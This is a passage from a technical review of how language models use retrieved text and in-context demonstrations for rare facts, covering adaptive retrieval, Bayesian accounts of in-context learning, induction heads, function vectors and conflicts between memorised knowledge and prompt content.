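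Li and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia passages only for the highest-scoring fifth of questions. With Llama 2, this raised the word overlap between answers and references on Natural Questions from 42.1 to 42.9 and made the system about twice as fast. Across six systems, the gains on that dataset ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 points, and the systems ran two to seven times as fast. Speedups above fivefold are puzzling, because even if the other four fifths of the questions took no time at all, a system that previously retrieved for every question should become at most five times as fast unless something else changed.

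The results suggest that most questions didn't need a passage, but they don't show that the score identifies the ones that did. Li and colleagues report no detection accuracy, and they don't compare their choice with a random fifth of the questions. Word frequency, the part of the formula that measures rarity most directly, contributed least. Removing it lowered the overlap by only 0.2 points, while removing the gradient lowered it by 2.1.

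Calculating M also requires the reference answer, which a system doesn't have when it answers a real question. Even with the reference, the numerator can miss the questions that matter. A wrong answer with an average probability of 0.1 gives |0 − 0.1| = 0.1, and a perfect answer with an average probability of 0.9 gives the same value, |1 − 0.9| = 0.1. Only the denominator can differ between these cases.

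A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it needs to look something up. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) tested this on 1,271 questions about recent events and rare facts, keeping only those on which GPT-4's unaided answer shared no words with the reference answer. GPT-3.5 asked for retrieval on 49.3% of them and GPT-4 on 67.6% of a smaller sample. All the models were worse at recognising that they needed help with long-tail questions than with questions about recent events. A date or a phrase such as "last week" can show that a question is about something new, but an obscure name is a weaker sign that the model needs to look something up.

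The researchers then added the current date and four demonstrations to the prompt. Two were long-tail questions that GPT-4 had failed to answer correctly, retrieved for their similarity to the test question and marked as needing a search. The other two were easy questions marked as not needing one. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 triggered retrieval on 86.3% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83.2%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 35.8%, close to the 38.2% it reached when it always received passages. Retrieved demonstrations can thus help a model identify questions it can't answer without a search, even if they don't help it recall the answers. However, all 1,271 questions needed retrieval, so a model that always triggered it would have scored 100%, and these figures don't show how often the models triggered it unnecessarily.

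Neither study tried withholding examples, but we can estimate from Yu and colleagues' figures how accurate a detector of easy questions would have to be. With BM25's examples, GPT-4 changed its answer on easy questions that made up about 2.8% of the total, so withholding examples from all easy questions could raise accuracy by at most 2.8 points. About 44% of the questions were hard, and examples corrected roughly 46% of those. If the detector mistook more than about one in seven hard questions for easy ones, the lost corrections would cancel the benefit. On *RetrievalQA*, GPT-4 failed to request retrieval on about one in three questions with the basic prompt and one in six with the improved one.

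## Theory and measurements inside models

Withholding examples from easy questions makes sense only if examples help more with facts the model has learned weakly than with facts it has learned well. A theory of how a model combines the prompt with what it learned in training should predict which questions benefit most. According to the best-known theory, the model uses the examples to infer which task it has been given.

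### Inferring the task from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start by observing that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is not a normal document, but a model can still infer a concept in which nationalities follow names.

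They write the model's prediction as

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is a weighted average over all concepts. The first factor is the probability of the output if a given concept is the right one, and the second is the weight, the probability of that concept given the prompt. Demonstrations shift the weights towards the right concept. This is Bayesian inference, which revises an initial degree of belief, called the prior, using evidence.

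After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of a wrong concept θ, relative to the right one θ*, by

exp(n · r(θ)), where r(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

If r(θ) settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. For example, if each demonstration is half as likely under the wrong concept, five demonstrations divide its relative weight by 32.

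Prompts also contain jumps that ordinary documents lack, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main theorem therefore has a distinguishability condition, which requires the information in each example that separates the right concept from every other concept to outweigh the error the jumps add. When this condition holds, the model's top answer becomes the best one possible under the right concept as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples still reduce the error even when the condition fails.

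The proof assumes that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. It also needs five further assumptions:

- Only certain hidden states produce the separator between examples, and they always do.
- The separator is not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Each example starts roughly as text after a separator would in training.
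- The right concept is among those in the training data.
- No relevant word or transition has zero probability.

Finally, Xie and colleagues assume that the model has matched the distribution of its training text exactly. Real models match it only approximately, and they do worst on facts that appear only a few times, so the theory leaves out the weakness that makes long-tail questions difficult.

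The theory was tested on small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The examples did not help when all the training text came from one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. In some settings, a few examples did worse than none, perhaps because the prompt's unusual layout interfered with prediction. The theory also suggests that random labels often did little harm because the inputs alone give evidence about the concept.

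However, inferring the task does not supply a missing fact. In the earlier example, demonstrations showing that the answer was a town raised Kragerø's probability from 20% to 36%. A thousand more would not change it, because they are evidence about the task, and the 36% depends on what the weights contain about Brennholt. Inferring a narrower concept, such as the birthplaces of coastal engineers, has a similar limit because the concept covers many people.

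### Examples that identify one rule

Some demonstrations give better evidence about the task than others. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Both pairs fit either "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals and point to New York.

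For a task that was represented in training, they derive the bound

| model's probability − correct probability for the task | ≤ β · exp(−αN) + ε

N is the number of demonstrations, and α is the evidence each one provides against the competing task hardest to rule out. β covers influences that don't grow with N, such as the prior, and ε is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The bound holds once N is large enough. A task absent from training has a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can select it as a single task, although a model may still perform it as a series of familiar steps.

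In experiments from October 2026, Tong and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models pairs linking countries to sports or companies to people, such as founders. For each task, they made one pool of ten pairs that several rules could explain and another of ten that identified one rule more clearly. They used the same test questions for both pools.

| Task and model size | Demonstrations | Ambiguous | Identifying | Difference |
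|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30 billion weights | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | +5.4 |
| Sports, 30 billion weights | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | +39.5 |
| Sports, 235 billion weights | 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% | +15.6 |
| Sports, 235 billion weights | 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% | +40.0 |
| People, 30 billion weights | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% | +17.3 |
| People, 30 billion weights | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% | +17.0 |
| People, 235 billion weights | 2 | 71.3% | 94.0% | +22.7 |
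| People, 235 billion weights | 8 | 64.8% | 84.5% | +19.7 |

On the sports task, the advantage of identifying examples grew with the number of examples, as the theory predicts. It didn't grow on the people task, where the larger model did worse with eight examples than with two.

The models probably knew several sports for each country, and the better examples showed which one to give. These examples mostly used distinctive national sports, so they may also have narrowed the range of possible answers. The effect was large partly because the prompts, unlike most factual questions, never stated the rule and showed only a country, a question mark and a sport.

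Tong and colleagues also ran a test in which they could calculate the evidence exactly. The hidden rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with each answer replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The inputs (0, 0) give 0 under all three rules, so they don't help identify the rule. When about a quarter of the examples were informative, the probability that an ideal Bayesian calculation assigned to the wrong rules fell from 50% after one example to 0.03% after 32. Small transformers trained on the task also improved, as Bayes' rule predicts, but much more slowly, with their error falling from 66% to 13%.

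### A Bayesian illustration

The same rule can describe beliefs about an answer instead of a task. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of any model. Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence in the prompt that favours the right answer by 9 to 1 makes the odds even and raises the probability to 0.50. Misleading evidence of the same strength divides the original odds by 9.

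| Initial confidence in the right answer | After helpful evidence | Change | After misleading evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.68 | −0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | +0.07 | 0.001 | −0.01 |

Weakly known facts gain the most. With evidence of this strength, the largest possible gain in probability is from 0.25 to 0.75. Sorting questions by whether the model failed would put facts at 0.10 and 0.01 in the same "hard" group, although the evidence helps far more with the fact at 0.10.

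A model needs much stronger evidence for facts it doesn't know. The evidence must favor the correct answer by 99 to 1 to raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and by 499 to 1 if the model is guessing a year from 500 equally likely possibilities. Only text that nearly states the answer is likely to be that strong. More demonstrations about other people may not help much, because examples about five engineers from the Norwegian coast all give roughly the same hint. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also models evidence as growing more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

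Confidence has the furthest to fall on well-known facts. A model that always gives its most likely answer would still be right at a confidence of 0.68, but a second piece of equally misleading evidence would cut that to 0.19. If confidence started at 0.999, one such piece would lower it only to 0.99. The largest drop that one piece could cause is from 0.75 to 0.25.

Retrieved texts are often a mix of helpful and misleading, and a model may be unable to tell them apart. If the model's confidence in a fact starts at 0.95, 86% of the texts would have to be helpful to keep its average confidence from falling, compared with 18% if it starts at 0.10. The same retriever could therefore help with rare facts and do harm with common ones. Wikipedia paragraphs sometimes did such harm when GPT-3 answered questions about popular subjects.

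### Retrieved text as noisy demonstrations

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, analyse this mixture by treating each retrieved text as a demonstration whose answer contains some error. Their proofs concern linear regression, where an answer is a weighted sum of the input's features plus random noise. The prompt contains m ordinary examples and n retrieved ones whose inputs are close to the test input. The model is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of one part of a transformer.

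When the retrieved inputs are close to the test input and all the retrieved answers are equally noisy, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

σ² + [ d·m·σ² + d²·n·σᵣ² ] / (m + n)² + ‖β‖² · [ d/m + d² · (n/(m + n))² ]

Here d is the number of features, σ² and σᵣ² are the noise in ordinary and retrieved answers, and ‖β‖² measures the size of the true weights. The middle term is error from noise, and it shrinks as n grows because the noise averages out. The last term is bias, a systematic error, and its second part grows with n until it levels off. A few retrieved examples can therefore help, but adding more can eventually do harm. The best number of retrieved examples hardly depends on m, and the benefit of choosing it shrinks quickly as m grows.

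A version with one feature shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the rule is y = 3x and the test input is 2, so the right answer is 6. The model averages x·y over the examples and multiplies the result by the test input. If the examples' inputs are spread around 0 with a variance of 1, as in training, the average is 3 and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. But if every example matches the test input exactly, with x = 2 and y = 6, the average is 12 and the prediction is 24. The prediction is wrong even though every example is correct, because the model's fixed weights are suited to inputs that are more spread out.

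Guo and colleagues also analyse retrieval in which lower-ranked examples are farther away and noisier. The bounds can then grow without limit as the system adds examples. None of these proofs covers a full language model, and the linear model has no stored facts. Each prompt has a new rule that the model must infer from the examples, so the theory has no distinction between rare and common facts.

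The researchers compared the theory with exact-match scores from two older retrieval models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Retrieved training questions raised accuracy quickly at first, but adding too many lowered it. Wikipedia passages helped more slowly and steadily. This fits the theory, but the nearest training questions may also have repeated the test questions, while later ones did not. A few training questions helped more than the same number of passages, but the researchers had searched only a random tenth of the Wikipedia index, which must have left out many passages that contained the answer.

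Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, extended this work in September 2026 to fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. In their setup, a retriever chooses one of several datasets to add to a small target dataset. The more clearly the datasets differ relative to the noise, the less likely it is to choose the wrong one. A wrong choice adds bias, so on average retrieval adds at least

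δ · (n/(m + n))² · Δ²

to the squared error, where δ is the chance of a wrong choice, m and n are the sizes of the target and retrieved datasets, and Δ is the smallest distance between the true weights for the target and those for any other dataset. With equal sizes and a 10% failure rate, that is 0.025Δ². If the failure rate is low enough, fine-tuning on the retrieved data does better than using either the target data alone or all the datasets together.

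Lad and Hao then let the noise grow with an example's rank in the search results. The error of the simple averaging model grows without limit, even when the retriever chooses the right dataset. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, avoids this because it corrects for the spread of the inputs. In the one-feature example, it would divide 12 by the average of x², which is 4, and recover the correct slope of 3. Giving less weight to unreliable examples also solved the problem in simulations.

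These results, too, are proved only for linear regression. Lad and Hao assume the fine-tuned model behaves like least squares, and they tested the theory only on simulated data. Another theoretical paper from 2026, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divides a model's error into its distance from an ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. It bounds that distance for a transformer with uniform attention, which is also a simplification.

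### Copying heads and task vectors

Researchers can look inside real models for signs of these processes. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later reaches A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

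*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how this happens in two steps. A head in one layer records at B that the preceding word was A. When A appears again, a head in a later layer uses that record to find B and copies it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on such heads by switching them off. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

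In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words or their meanings and help with tasks such as translation. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy exact pieces of text, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it. Both kinds of head could help a model reuse the answer when a demonstration asks the test question in different words.

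Retrieved examples are less useful when none of them contains the answer. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) analyses a simplified induction head that averages the answers in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose questions resemble the test question. For Brennholt, the head would average two wrong answers, Larvik and Arendal. The paper proves that such irrelevant answers make the prediction noisier.

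Other heads seem to carry information about the task itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated this information as follows:

1. They gave a model many prompts with demonstrations of one task, such as naming capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last word.
2. They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompts no longer showed a rule.
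3. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured how much the right answer's probability rose.
4. They took the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs for one task. The result is that task's function vector.

They used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They then added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed a new input with no demonstrations. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

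The vector for naming capitals is the same for every country, so it can't contain the answer for any particular one. When it leads a model to respond to "Poland" with "Warsaw", the link between the two must come from the model's weights. This is good evidence that demonstrations can help a model use a stored fact without containing that fact themselves.

But the vector mainly specifies what to do with a bare word such as "Poland", and a complete question already makes that clear. Todd and colleagues also report accuracy on inputs that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, and the six tasks involve familiar words and countries. The results therefore don't show that a vector can help a model recall a weakly stored fact, and a vector can't add a fact that was never stored.

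*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are distinct, though related. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors by a different method from Todd and colleagues'. On one task, the newer method selected only two of the ten heads that theirs did, but its vector worked at least as well. Information about a task may therefore be spread over more heads than any one method selects.

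### Memory against the prompt

The Bayesian illustration predicts that a prompt will override a model's memory more readily for weakly known facts than for well-known ones. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that contradict a model's memory, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts after allowing for alternative names. They recorded whether a model answered with its memorised city or the one in the prompt.

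They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models relied more on memory, starting with the most common countries. We would expect this if frequent repetition gives a model a stronger prior.

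Models were also less likely to accept a common false city, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. In Bayesian terms, a model that knows Beijing as China's capital has more reason to doubt that it is also Poland's.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick then measured how far each head pushed the model towards either city. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, one of the 384 heads pushed strongly towards the memorised one. Reversing and weakening that head's output made the model give the prompt's city 88% of the time and the memorised city 4%, but it was harder to make the model rely more on its memory.

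Later work suggests that these roles are less clearly divided. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also found memory heads and context heads in later layers, and found that removing some of them could shift a model towards either its memory or the context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues that the two roles overlap.

*ClashEval* (2024) measured confidence directly instead of using frequency. On six sets of questions, it compared the probability a model gave its own answer with how often the model chose a different value from retrieved text. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the model chose the retrieved value 1 to 4.5 points less often. Models were therefore more likely to keep remembered answers they were confident in, as Bayes' rule predicts, but only slightly so in some subjects.

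In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models (*Memory vs. Context?*). A country's frequency had an effect in 17 models but had none in the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even the less common capitals securely. Their frequency measure, drawn from a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news, may also be a poor match for Qwen3's training text. In either case, country names are hardly long-tail subjects for a current model.

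Fouilhé and colleagues also tested models on facts such as who wrote a book, without any contradiction in the prompt. GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named no author correctly. When such a model accepts a false author from the prompt, it has no memory of the right one for the prompt to override. This case resembles the bottom row of the illustration, where a false statement has almost nothing to overcome.

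Training may itself teach models to rely on memory for common items and on the prompt for rare ones. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) trained small models on data in which a few classes were very common and many were rare. The models stored the common classes in their weights and never memorised the rare ones. When the data was about as imbalanced as natural language, the same model could learn common classes and also use examples in the prompt for new ones. Both this study and the capitals experiment suggest that a model will readily use an answer in the prompt when its memory is weak, but they provide less evidence about prompts that don't contain an answer.

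### Departures from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian reasoner would ignore irrelevant text, but language models often don't. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. A passage of about 128 tokens raised the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text made some Qwen3 and Ministral models give the false capital less often. The wording of the question mattered even more. Replacing the usual question with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B relied on its memory by 95 percentage points.

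Models also tend to give their own knowledge too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight that models put on their prior beliefs and found that it was below 1, the Bayesian value, in every case it measured. A weight of 0.5, for example, would replace the prior odds with their square root. The misleading evidence in the illustration would then cut confidence in a well-known fact from 0.95 to 0.33, rather than to the 0.68 that Bayes' rule predicts.

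*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added a context containing a wrong answer. Although the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, a Qwen model was then right only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%. A Bayesian reasoner would need evidence favoring the wrong answer by 171 to 1 to lower its confidence in the right answer from 0.95 to 0.10. The models seem to have treated the context as almost certainly true. A demonstration about someone else doesn't state an answer to the test question, so it should do much less harm.

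A more formal objection concerns the martingale property. A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its next piece of evidence to move its belief in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted for that. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property.

Some behaviour does loosely fit the Bayesian picture. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that models favour common words when the context provides little information, and less so as it provides more. Shuffling a passage's words, which removes most of its meaning, left the preference strong. A model with little information about Brennholt might therefore favour Oslo over Kragerø partly because Oslo is a more common word, and informative demonstrations could weaken that preference.

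One result from Fouilhé and colleagues comes closer to testing demonstrations. They inserted true statements about the capitals of other countries between the false statement and the question. Pythia models of nearly all sizes gave the false capital less often as these lists grew longer. Distance from the false statement can't fully explain this, because the passage about plant cells had the opposite effect in the larger Pythia models. The true statements may have suggested that the task was to name real capitals, which would have favoured answers from the model's memory. But the models may not have given the correct capital more often, since they could also have copied a capital from the list.

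These measurements only partly support the Bayesian account for rare facts. They suggest that models more readily replace a weakly stored fact with an answer in the prompt, though the pattern is less regular than Bayes' rule predicts. But most used prompts that contained a competing answer, and none tested whether demonstrations without the answer help most with weakly stored facts.
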